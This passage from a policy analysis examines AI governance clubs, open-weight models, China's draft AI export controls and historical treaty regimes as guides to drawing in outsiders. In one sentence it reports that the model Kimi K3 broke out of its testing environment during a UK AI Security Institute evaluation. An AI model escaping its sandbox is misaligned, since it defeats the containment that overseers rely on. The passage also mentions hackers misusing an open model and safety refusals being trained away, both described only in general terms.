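China has invited its rivals too. In October it proposed that the European Commission join WAICO, and the Commission told national experts about the offer, according to Zerkalo.az, which relays a report from Brussels. No EU country was a member, and the Commission had already signed Pax Silica for the whole Union. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that in November, shortly before President Trump was due at a summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join. China has little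 to lose by asking, because WAICO would gain the members it most lacks if the EU and the United States accepted, and China could say they chose to stay out if they refused.

Which states count as outsiders therefore depends on the agreement. The United States is outside WAICO, while China and most of Africa are outside both Pax Silica and the Council of Europe convention. When American and Chinese officials complain about states outside their own groups, they may each be describing members of the other's group.

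### Kazakhstan in both groups

As of late October 2026, Kazakhstan was the only state in both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to RUSI. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the opening of the World AI Conference and spoke second, before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. Tokayev said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

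The United States supplies the computing technology that Kazakhstan could least easily get elsewhere. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud service from Astana. In June 2026 the government also signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The site is planned to have 100,000 advanced chips and an investment of 10 billion dollars. Much of this is still at the planning stage. On 2 October, Kazakh partners and Firebird signed only an initial agreement to build a data centre, and the minister plans to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into use in 2027.

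Kazakhstan's case is weak evidence that membership of Pax Silica itself gives a country access to chips. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, which American export licensing had delayed in 2024, began work in July 2025, so the country had obtained advanced American chips five months before Pax Silica existed. The Firebird agreements came in the same month as Kazakhstan's signature in Washington, and the two may be connected, but a government that wanted export licences had reason to please the United States in any case. The case still gives the club view some support, since Kazakhstan plainly behaves as if American goodwill matters.

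China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI systems, although RUSI finds the full extent harder to establish. WAICO also gives Kazakhstan a founding member's seat in an organisation that plans to work on technical standards. That seat is worth more to Kazakhstan than to a large power, because Kazakhstan's market is too small to set standards by its size.

Kazakhstan also has materials to offer. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Only Canada supplied those reactors with more. One Kazakh plant makes nuclear-fuel pellets as well as beryllium, tantalum and niobium products, and a mining company plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year. A state that only wanted free benefits would have less to bargain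 with, so the free-rider label fits Kazakhstan badly, at least on supply chains.

The newspaper places the double membership in a long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy, under which Kazakhstan seeks practical relations with competing powers and avoids aligning exclusively with any of them. Suppose American technology alone were worth 5 to such a state, Chinese technology alone 3, and both together 6, because they do some of the same jobs. A state cut off from American technology would lose 5 if it had no other supplier, but only 3 if it also had Chinese technology. Suppose also that joining a safety agreement would leave the state 4 worse off, and that the United States threatened to cut off supplies if it stayed out. The state would join if it had only the American supply, but not if it had both. Hedging therefore weakens the leverage on which the club view relies. This protection shrinks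 as the state comes to depend on things that only one side can provide. If 100,000 American chips do arrive at Ekibastuz, Chinese equipment will replace a smaller part of what Kazakhstan could lose.

Kazakhstan's promises in return are much less clear. The Times of Central Asia treats the country's commitments through WAICO, and their effect on particular Pax Silica projects, as open questions. Pax Silica aims to build trusted supply chains, secure investment and protect sensitive technology from undue access, which could conflict with WAICO's purpose of widening access to AI. For example, the United States might object if a Chinese company rented time on the chips at Ekibastuz. The State Department has drafted a letter warning partners against belonging to competing initiatives, so Kazakhstan may soon have to clarify its commitments.

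### What the memberships require on safety

Neither of the documents Kazakhstan signed is known to require it to test a model, secure a data centre against theft or stop a dangerous training run. A mine could pass Pax Silica's checks on ownership and investment and still supply a data centre that trains an untested system.

WAICO's stated aims include safety, and its founding agreement refers to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its functions are more modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three main ones: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. Standards could improve safety if members agreed on how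 to test models, but they could equally concern file formats and data labels. China's foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the global South.

The Council of Europe convention requires more, but its effect on companies may be small. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effectiveness. Private companies build nearly all the most capable systems, so a government could ratify the convention without much changing how the laboratories in its territory operate.

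Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, five months before it signed the Pax Silica declaration, so neither membership can have produced the law. Kazakhstan would have been bound to enforce it even if it had joined neither group. Its regulator's inspections and the security of the chips at Ekibastuz are better evidence of whether the country has become more careful with AI than its two signatures are. Other states' membership of these groups is likewise evidence of what they want from the United States or China, but hardly any evidence that they have adopted a safety regime.

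## Whether open model releases remove the reason to join

A government may not need to join Pax Silica, WAICO or any other group to get a capable AI model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) recounts how the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights in January 2025, and how Chinese developers have kept publishing such models since. Members of a group cannot withhold a model that outsiders have already copied, so the club view's assumption that members can withhold what outsiders need fails for these models.

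### What a download provides

The hypothetical health ministry could download an open-weight model and run it in its own data centre. Patients' files would stay in the building, no foreign company could close the ministry's account, and an order like the one that took Fable 5 away in June 2026 would not affect it. The ministry would also take on no safety duty, so it could use the model without testing it or reporting its failures to anyone. The developer's licence may still set limits. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not always come with the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model.

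Developers in several countries have built national models on foreign weights. Kazakhstan's KazLLM builds on Llama, from the American company Meta. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. So does a model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja, which received money from Japan's national AI programme. The programme also helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest Japanese model when it came out in March 2026. Its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Japan was one of the first members of Pax Silica, an American-led group, but publicly funded Japanese developers still chose Chinese weights.

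In a November 2026 Bloomberg report on Chinese developers, Ding and Anderson write that Qwen has ranked among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families. Downloads are only a rough guide to dependence, because one copy can serve a whole ministry and a programmer may download ten models and keep none.

A state can download an open model for free, but it still needs chips to run it. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A state that cannot afford this hardware has to use a smaller model or rent capacity from a foreign cloud company, which could cut off its access. A club that controls chips therefore keeps some leverage over states that download open models.

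A download also gives the ministry only one version of the model. The ministry can train that version further on its own language and records, but it cannot produce the next one because it lacks the data, specialists and computing power. It has to wait for the developer to release another.

Many safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers, stay with the company that hosts a model. A ministry that runs its own copy of an open model has to provide its own safeguards or go without. Refusals learned in training come with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. Some of the developer's other choices also come with the weights. Webster says Chinese models have a degree of political discipline built in at release, so a school system that adopts one may import limits on what the model will say about Chinese politics.

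### What a club can still withhold

If a club withholds its closed models from outsiders but open models are available, an outsider loses only the difference in value between the best closed model and the best open one. Suppose a state values the best closed model at 10, and joining the safety agreement would leave it 4 worse off, not counting access to that model. With no open alternative, it loses 10 by staying out, so it joins. If it can download an open model worth 8, it loses only 2 by staying out, so it doesn't join. If open models then fall behind and the best one is worth only 5, it loses 5 by staying out and has a reason to join.

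How far open models trail the leading models depends on the task. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, described GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. That month, a joint American and British government analysis, which Webster cites, rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic's claim that Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities behind the June order may also be true, since a model can find a few flaws and still be much worse at planning and carrying out a whole attack.

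A tax office loses little by drafting letters with last year's model, but a central bank that relies on the same model for security may lose a great deal if its attackers have a newer one. When open models are available, a club therefore has the most leverage over states that want the newest systems for security work. Members would also be most reluctant to share those systems.

Open models can also stop a club from growing. In the twenty-state example, each member imposed a loss of 0.25 on every outsider, and an outsider gained by joining once the club had eleven members. If open models offset a fifth of that loss, it would fall to 0.2, and the club would need thirteen members before another state gained by joining. If they offset half of it, the last state would stay out even if the other nineteen had joined, because it would get 16.625 outside and 16.5 as a member.

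This calculation assumes that loss of access to AI is the whole penalty. A trade penalty would survive open releases, because downloading a model does not give access to foreign markets. Under the import rule that Trager and colleagues propose, a textile company that designed its cloth with model weights from an uncertified country could lose its customers in member states. But customs officers would struggle to enforce the rule. Establishing what Rakuten had built its model on required looking at the configuration files, and officers inspecting a roll of cloth are unlikely to learn which model helped to design it.

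### Dependence on the publisher

Open releases can also make outsiders dependent on whoever publishes the weights. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still letting models out but is making clear that it can stop them. Homeland Security Newswire makes a similar point about WAICO, which could spread Chinese open models but could also ration them. A state that had built its public services on these models would then have a reason to join the publisher's organisation, even if it disliked the terms.

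This dependence is weaker than dependence on a hosted model such as Fable 5, whose users lost access in an evening. If a developer stops publishing weights, its users lose nothing immediately, and their copies become outdated only as better models appear elsewhere. The state in the example could keep its downloaded model while the model's relative value fell from 8 towards 5, and join a club only when the loss exceeded 4. The risk of a future cut-off is therefore a weak reason to join now, unless the club plans to offer latecomers worse terms.

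Whether companies keep publishing their models' weights depends partly on business. According to Webster, publishing brings Chinese companies attention, investors, skilled staff and possibly customers for their cloud services. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for them to serve many users while they train the next model, and open weights let users run the model on their own hardware. A company with more chips, or more need of revenue, might prefer to sell access. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has already unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing its weights. Sea-Lion's developers can keep the Qwen version they have, but they cannot build on the full version of the new one.

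States that build national models on open ones could switch to another supplier. In March 2026 the American chipmaker Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral AI, Sarvam and other companies to develop advanced open models. Shivam notes that Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because wider use of AI can increase demand for its chips. Switching to a different base model means repeating much of the training, but having publishers in several countries makes it harder for any one government to cut everyone off.

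### Misuse on both sides of the agreement

The harm from an open release reaches members and outsiders alike. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. An agreement that restricted its members' models would not have protected those organisations from a model released outside the agreement.

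Containing a dangerous capability depends on the weakest link, because one publisher can undo everyone else's restraint and nobody can recall the copies. A country whose companies publish the most capable weights can therefore do a great deal to limit misuse elsewhere by signing an agreement, while a country that only downloads models can do little. Members would have reason to offer the publishing country more than they offered a hundred downloaders.

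Defenders can use open weights too. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, another group that Shivam describes, argues that security teams need AI systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own infrastructure. A small state outside every agreement could use an open model to search its hospital software for weaknesses without a foreign company's permission. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly the state fixes the weaknesses it finds, and a poor state may be slow.

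Open models also expose the publisher's own country to risk. In August 2026, Webster doubted that Beijing would restrict them for fear of dissidents, because the government already monitors its domestic internet closely. But he thought it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests would lead Beijing to restrict them. China proposed new controls two months later.

### China's draft export catalogue

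China's commerce ministry had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to both closed and more open models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies whose export the draft would prohibit and 17 whose export it would restrict.

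Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, itemises them. The proposed prohibitions cover tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". The technologies that would need a licence include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, certain chip designs, and the weights, source code and architecture of any large model that meets one of these tests:

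- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Accounts of the draft differ on whether size alone is enough to subject a model to control. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size test as applying to models trained on "important data", a category of information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal follow the draft item by item and treat the data and the size as separate grounds for control, so on their reading size alone is enough.

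荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, names three models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below that limit, with 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. More models will probably exceed the limit, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. Under the ranking test, a smaller model needs a licence only while it is in the top ten, so foreign users could get older models more easily than new ones.

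The way a model reaches a foreign user matters as much as its size.

| Route to a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Online use through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
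| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| Unpublished weights of a restricted model, delivered to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Officials can therefore intervene most easily before a developer first publishes a model. The commerce ministry promised that automatic licences would in effect let companies export as soon as they filed, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, thought it unclear what this would mean in practice. Under the ordinary procedure, an exporter must obtain a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days, before it begins substantive negotiations, and then a permit, which can take another 15, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar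 PV Technologies* (2026). A ministry abroad that wanted its own copy of an unpublished Chinese model could wait nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. If officials handled open releases in the same way, outsiders would depend on Beijing's consent for each new model.

One part of the proposal took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) reported the claim in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* but had not verified it, and neither company had replied to Reuters. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is a way of gathering information, not a licence,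 so it is also unclear what rights the companies could have obtained. Still, the post suggests that people close to the state wanted foreign users to expect more releases.

The ministry also promised to make it easier for WAICO's members to get the technology exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together, and to support those exports. This is a small step towards a club, since it ties better access to membership. But WAICO has no known safety requirements for members, so a state could get that access without testing or securing anything. The promise adds little for published weights, which non-members can download too. It could matter more for unpublished models and for technical help in running them.

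The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a Global Times commentary by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defended the proposal and reported that the consultation had ended, but mentioned no final catalogue. On 20 November Akin described the scope of the controls as unsettled, and an analysis Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December still treats the text as a draft. Registration was therefore probably the only new duty in force for AI exporters at the start of December.

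### Adoption without joining, or national control

Chinese developers have made some of their models less useful for attacks. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the export proposal, and a company has reason to remove capabilities that its government may soon forbid it to export. But the proposal cannot explain why Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. The earlier talks with officials may have encouraged Z.ai, or it may simply have been cautious.

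One method is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot remove all the risk. Once a model has been downloaded, this method should hold up better than a filter, because a user would have to train the model in the missing skill instead of just switching the filter off. Every country benefits, including those that haven't signed an agreement or paid anything.

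Calling this adoption without joining would require naming an agreement whose rules China was following. The commerce ministry says that it drew on common international practice and that other major economies also control such exports, but it names no agreement. The restrictions resemble American practice in that Anthropic has also kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release. But two governments can adopt similar restrictions because they fear the same attacks, without either accepting a common standard.

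The catalogue's contents also point to national control. Besides malicious code, it lists voiceprint recognition, translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages, memory-chip design and methods of making solar cells. These have more to do with state security and commercial advantage than with AI accidents. 荣 traces the policy partly to the AI agent Manus. Its Chinese developers moved their headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta for at least two billion dollars, but Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. The catalogue governs only exports, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system and still comply fully if it kept the system in China.

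Outsiders still benefit from safer Chinese models, but they have no promise that the restraint will last, and Beijing can change the catalogue without consulting them. The restraint would look more like adoption if Chinese developers tested their models to a standard agreed with other countries and kept the same limits in versions sold only at home. Published weights at least let foreign institutes test a model's capabilities without the developer's help. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the model broke out of the testing environment, and researchers concluded that it lacked cybersecurity controls. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest Qwen, which makes the full model harder to misuse but also harder for outsiders to examine.

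## What brought outsiders into earlier international regimes

In 1992, while two of its companies were under American sanctions, China promised in writing to follow the export guidelines of a missile-control group it had not joined. Other outsiders have joined a treaty when they risked losing trade, or rewritten their laws after foreign banks grew wary of them. But a state that joins under pressure might have joined anyway, and governments may choose to press the states most likely to give in. A convincing study therefore has to compare states under pressure with similar states that nobody pressed.

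### The ozone treaty and its trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs that manufacturers then used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator, and outside the treaty they could use the cheapest coolant while richer countries paid to protect the ozone layer.

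The parties to the Montreal Protocol made staying out more expensive. They banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. Restrictions on products such as refrigerators and car air conditioners followed. South Korea, which exported both refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. The parties could exempt a non-party from the restrictions if it proved that it met the same limits.

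The parties also made joining easier. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover these countries' additional costs. The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

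Barrett, whose models predict small coalitions, has credited the trade restrictions with much of this success. He also found that payments between states have a weakness, because nothing binds the payers. The fund may have avoided this problem because a donor that left the protocol would itself have faced the trade ban.

The ban's effect is hard to measure because it threatened every outsider from the same date, leaving no unthreatened outsiders for comparison. Ratification dates can show what kinds of country joined early, but they cannot easily separate the effect of the ban from that of the fund, which arrived within months of it. The behaviour of particular states is more informative. China and India had said they would not join without money, and they joined soon after they were offered it. South Korea is a better example of the trade threat because of its exports.

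Industry also came to support restrictions on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It had substitutes to sell, and a ban on CFCs would bring customers to companies that had them ready, so governments in the producing countries faced less resistance at home.

### Kyoto, where leaving was cheap

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to limit their greenhouse-gas emissions but did not restrict trade with outsiders. The United States signed but never ratified it. Months before the text was finished, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. American companies avoided its costs and kept their access to members' markets.

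Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, but this penalty did not affect a country that refused a target for that period. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later. Its environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

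Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol shows that an inducement from outside the treaty could still work. After the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. However, Russia had little to lose by accepting. Its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so the target required almost nothing of it and left it with spare allowances to sell.

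The contrast between Montreal and Kyoto fits the club view, but the treaties differed in more than their penalties. Manufacturers could replace CFCs at modest cost, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. A trade ban might therefore have failed to bring the United States into Kyoto, much as Nordhaus's simulated club failed at its highest carbon price.

### Joining the nuclear treaty late, or never

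The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that tested a weapon before 1967. Two of them, France and China, stayed out for 24 years. As non-members, they were not bound by the treaty's limits on nuclear exports or its promise to pursue disarmament. France told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party, so for most of that period it adopted the rules without joining.

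France and China both announced in 1991 that they would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both did so in 1992. The treaty let them keep their weapons, so they gave up little. By then, the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, and France and China were the only recognised nuclear powers still outside the treaty. The order of events suggests that they joined more out of concern about new nuclear states and their own reputations than because of any penalty. Two cases are too few to show which concern mattered more.

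India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Under the treaty's definition they would have to enter as states without nuclear weapons, and so give up the weapons they rely on against their neighbours. Staying out limited India's access to nuclear equipment. After its first test in 1974, the main suppliers tightened their rules, and in 1992 they agreed that, except for the five recognised nuclear powers, they would sell only to countries that opened all their civilian and military nuclear sites to inspection. India built its own reactors and kept its weapons. By 2008 the members wanted India's trade and friendship more than its signature, and the suppliers, urged on by the United States, exempted it from the rule.

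South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them as its government prepared to end apartheid, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Because it decided to disarm before it joined, its membership alone does not show that the treaty disarmed it. The treaty's total membership of about 190 states is also weak evidence of its effect, because most of them had no weapons programme to give up.

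The help that members receive may also have attracted some of them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security regimes in *Governing dual-use technologies* and found that organisations use benefits to encourage participation. The International Atomic Energy Agency supports civilian nuclear power, and the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry. The paper is a set of case studies, so it does not estimate how many governments would have stayed out without this help.

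### China's missile pledges

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial democracies created in 1987, is an understanding among exporters, not a treaty. Members agree to be especially reluctant to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China stayed outside and could earn money and influence by selling missiles that members would not.

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked exports of American satellites, which China wanted to launch on its own rockets for foreign customers. China promised in writing in February 1992 to observe the group's guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month. In August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions after concluding that Chinese companies had again sent missile technology to Pakistan. It lifted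 those too after China gave a more specific promise in October 1994. China made another pledge in November 2000, when the United States agreed to resume work on satellite licences, and published its own rules on missile exports in August 2002.

The repeated sequence makes it fairly likely that American pressure produced the pledges. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure changed China's exports, since the United States accused Chinese companies of breaking the first pledge within eighteen months. There is also no comparison case of a similar country that wanted satellites but faced no sanctions. China may have issued the 2002 rules partly because it had come to see uncontrolled exports as a danger to itself.

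In 1991 China could fairly be described as unwilling to join the group, but in 2004 it applied. The members decide by consensus and have not admitted it, so China remains outside even though it has adopted the guidelines, at least on paper.

### Foreign bribery and American prosecutors

The United States was the first country to forbid its companies to bribe foreign officials, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. American companies complained that foreign competitors kept paying bribes, and in 1988 Congress told the president to seek similar rules abroad. In 1997, 34 states signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. It now has 46 parties, but China and India have not joined.

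Companies from states outside an anti-bribery agreement can win contracts that members' companies no longer dare to bribe for. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) measured this effect in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, using data on 195 countries from 2000 to 2019. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery but used only the 658 that first emerged outside the company's home country, because counting the rest would have made a government that prosecuted its own companies look more corrupt than one that ignored bribery by its companies.

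The study compared companies from states that had entered the convention's strictest stage of review, which began in 2010, with companies from all other states, before and after the change. Where the two groups seldom competed, bribery by companies from the reviewed states fell by about as much as its earlier average. Where they competed most, bribery cases involving companies from the other states rose by nearly twice as much as cases involving companies from the reviewed states fell. The convention therefore reduced bribery by companies from the states it bound, but total bribery still rose in some markets.

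States that choose to join may already be more willing to fight bribery, so Crippa and colleagues also compared reviewed states only with signatories that had not yet reached the review stage. That left much less data, and they treat the result as only suggestive. The larger pattern gives outsiders a reason to stay out, which Barrett would call leakage, and that reason grows as members comply.

Many members did little either. By the end of 2008, only ten of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed a case. But American prosecutors can charge many foreign companies, including those with shares listed on an American exchange. In *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), Kaczmarek and Newman used data on the original OECD signatories from 1998 to 2008 to test whether such a prosecution led the company's home state to start enforcing its own law. A country's odds of bringing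 its first case in a given year were about twenty times higher after an American prosecution of one of its companies. For a country with a 1% chance, that increase would raise the chance to about 17%.

American prosecutions might have this effect by making other companies aware of the risk, helping local prosecutors obtain money and support, and giving opposition parties a scandal to campaign on. Germany and the United Kingdom each completed their first cases after American authorities had pursued one of their large companies.

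They are also large exporters whose companies do a lot of business in corrupt countries, so prosecutors in Washington, Berlin and London may all have been responding to the same supply of bribes. Acorn and Allen (2021) tested this explanation in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, a draft that follows 29 OECD countries from 1999 to 2018. Using official data and ten more years, they found that an American prosecution made a first case 4.5 times as likely. The figure fell to 2.9 in a model that also counted later cases, and the effect on those later cases was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

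They then added each country's exports to states with serious corruption, and the estimated effect on a first case fell to about 1.6 times, which could easily be chance. Exposure to corruption was a much better predictor. They estimate that doubling a country's exports to corrupt states makes enforcement about one and a half times as likely.

This is a strong objection to the figure of twenty, but it does not show that prosecutions had no effect. The first model contained only 18 first cases. The margin of error around the final estimate runs from about half the normal likelihood of a first case to more than four times it, so prosecutions may still have had a useful effect. Both studies also concern states that had already signed, so neither tests whether prosecuting Chinese or Indian companies would bring China or India into the convention.

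The treaty may have made the prosecutions possible, rather than the other way round. Brewster (2020) argues that American officials could expand enforcement because the convention made it legitimate to charge foreign competitors as well as American companies. Seven of the ten largest penalties had gone to foreign corporations. Brewster (2025), in *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, writes that foreign governments have often deferred to American prosecutors even when their own nationals were involved. A government that does this has less reason to build its own enforcement system, because the United States is already prosecuting the cases.

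American enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act may change what companies do. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, in *Policeman for the World*, found that it reduced investment in countries with a high risk of corruption, and by at least as much for foreign companies as for American ones. But pressure from one government can stop when that government changes its policy. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the act, and in June the Justice Department resumed them under narrower guidelines.

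### Blacklists and the banks

The Financial Action Task Force writes the main international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has 39 members. Most other countries had little say in writing the rules but belong to regional bodies that have promised to apply them. A country that ignored the rules could spare its banks the cost of checking customers and attract deposits from people who did not want to be checked.

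In 2000 and 2001 the Task Force listed 24 countries and territories as uncooperative. It had removed all of them by 2006 and then dropped the procedure, partly because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had criticised it. Since 2010 it has published new lists after its regular meetings. Most of the countries on them have promised to correct their faults, and the Task Force has asked governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

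The political scientist Julia Morse argues that even the milder listing works, because banks act on it. Banks can face heavy fines for failing to check risky customers, and a published list of countries is easy to use when deciding which customers are risky. Payments then take longer and cost more for customers in a listed country, and local banks urge their government to pass the required laws. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 had them about six years later.

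The timing fits Morse's explanation. In 2001 the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing, but the surge began nine years later, so that order alone does not easily explain it. Her examples fit less neatly. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines changed little when the country was first listed, but dropped sharply when it faced a more serious listing. Turkey, which was already a member, also faced a threat of suspension, so the list was not the only pressure on it.

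Her statistical evidence appears in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2020, first released in 2019). She compared countries' cross-border bank liabilities in quarters when they were listed and quarters when they were not, between 2010 and 2015, and found a significant fall during listing. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as size or legal tradition, but it cannot fully remove the effect of a sudden event, such as a banking scandal, that both frightens lenders and leads to a listing.

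Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, repeated the analysis and found that the model had dropped every observation with a missing value, leaving 656 of 3,288 observations and ten of the 47 listed countries. The fall remained when they removed the control variables but kept the small sample, and disappeared when they restored the missing countries. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment.

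Their result makes it unlikely that listing does large, widespread damage to bank lending. Listing could still hurt only certain countries, perhaps those with closer ties to foreign banks, and the ten countries with complete data may be of that kind. Payments may also fall even when lending does not. Records of transfers between banks suggest that countries newly placed on the milder list receive up to 10% fewer cross-border payments.

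The laws still spread, so governments may have acted out of fear of a loss that seldom came. Making such a threat takes members little effort, but the threat could weaken if governments learned from each other that listed countries had suffered little. A country becomes eligible for listing after a certain number of failing grades from the Task Force, so a better test of the lists would compare countries that just reached that number with countries that just missed it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways.

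### The six regimes compared

The years in the last column start at signing for the treaties, at the missile group's creation in 1987, and at the Task Force's first rules on terrorist financing in 2001.

| Regime | Outsider's substitutes | Cost of exclusion | Checking compliance | Change in domestic interests | Years until joining or complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Home-made CFCs, later other chemicals | Lost trade in CFCs and goods containing them | Fairly easy: few producers, visible trade | Chemical companies began to sell substitutes | China 4, India 5, last UN member 22 |
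| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Home-built reactors and weapons | Restricted nuclear trade, eased for India after 40 years | Hard at hidden sites | South Africa disarmed first; India, Pakistan and Israel did not | France and China 24; three states never |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | China's own missile industry | US sanctions on satellites and technology | Hard: parts and designs move secretly | China's rocket companies wanted foreign customers | China's written pledge 5, its export rules 15, membership never |
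| Anti-Bribery Convention | Business won with bribes | Low, apart from US prosecution | Hard: payments are secret | Members' companies wanted competitors bound too | Croatia and Romania 26; China and India never |
| Financial Action Task Force | Few alternatives to the large foreign banks | Disputed: slower payments, perhaps less lending | Easy for laws, hard for enforcement | Local banks asked for stricter laws | About 14 for strong laws in over 100 states |
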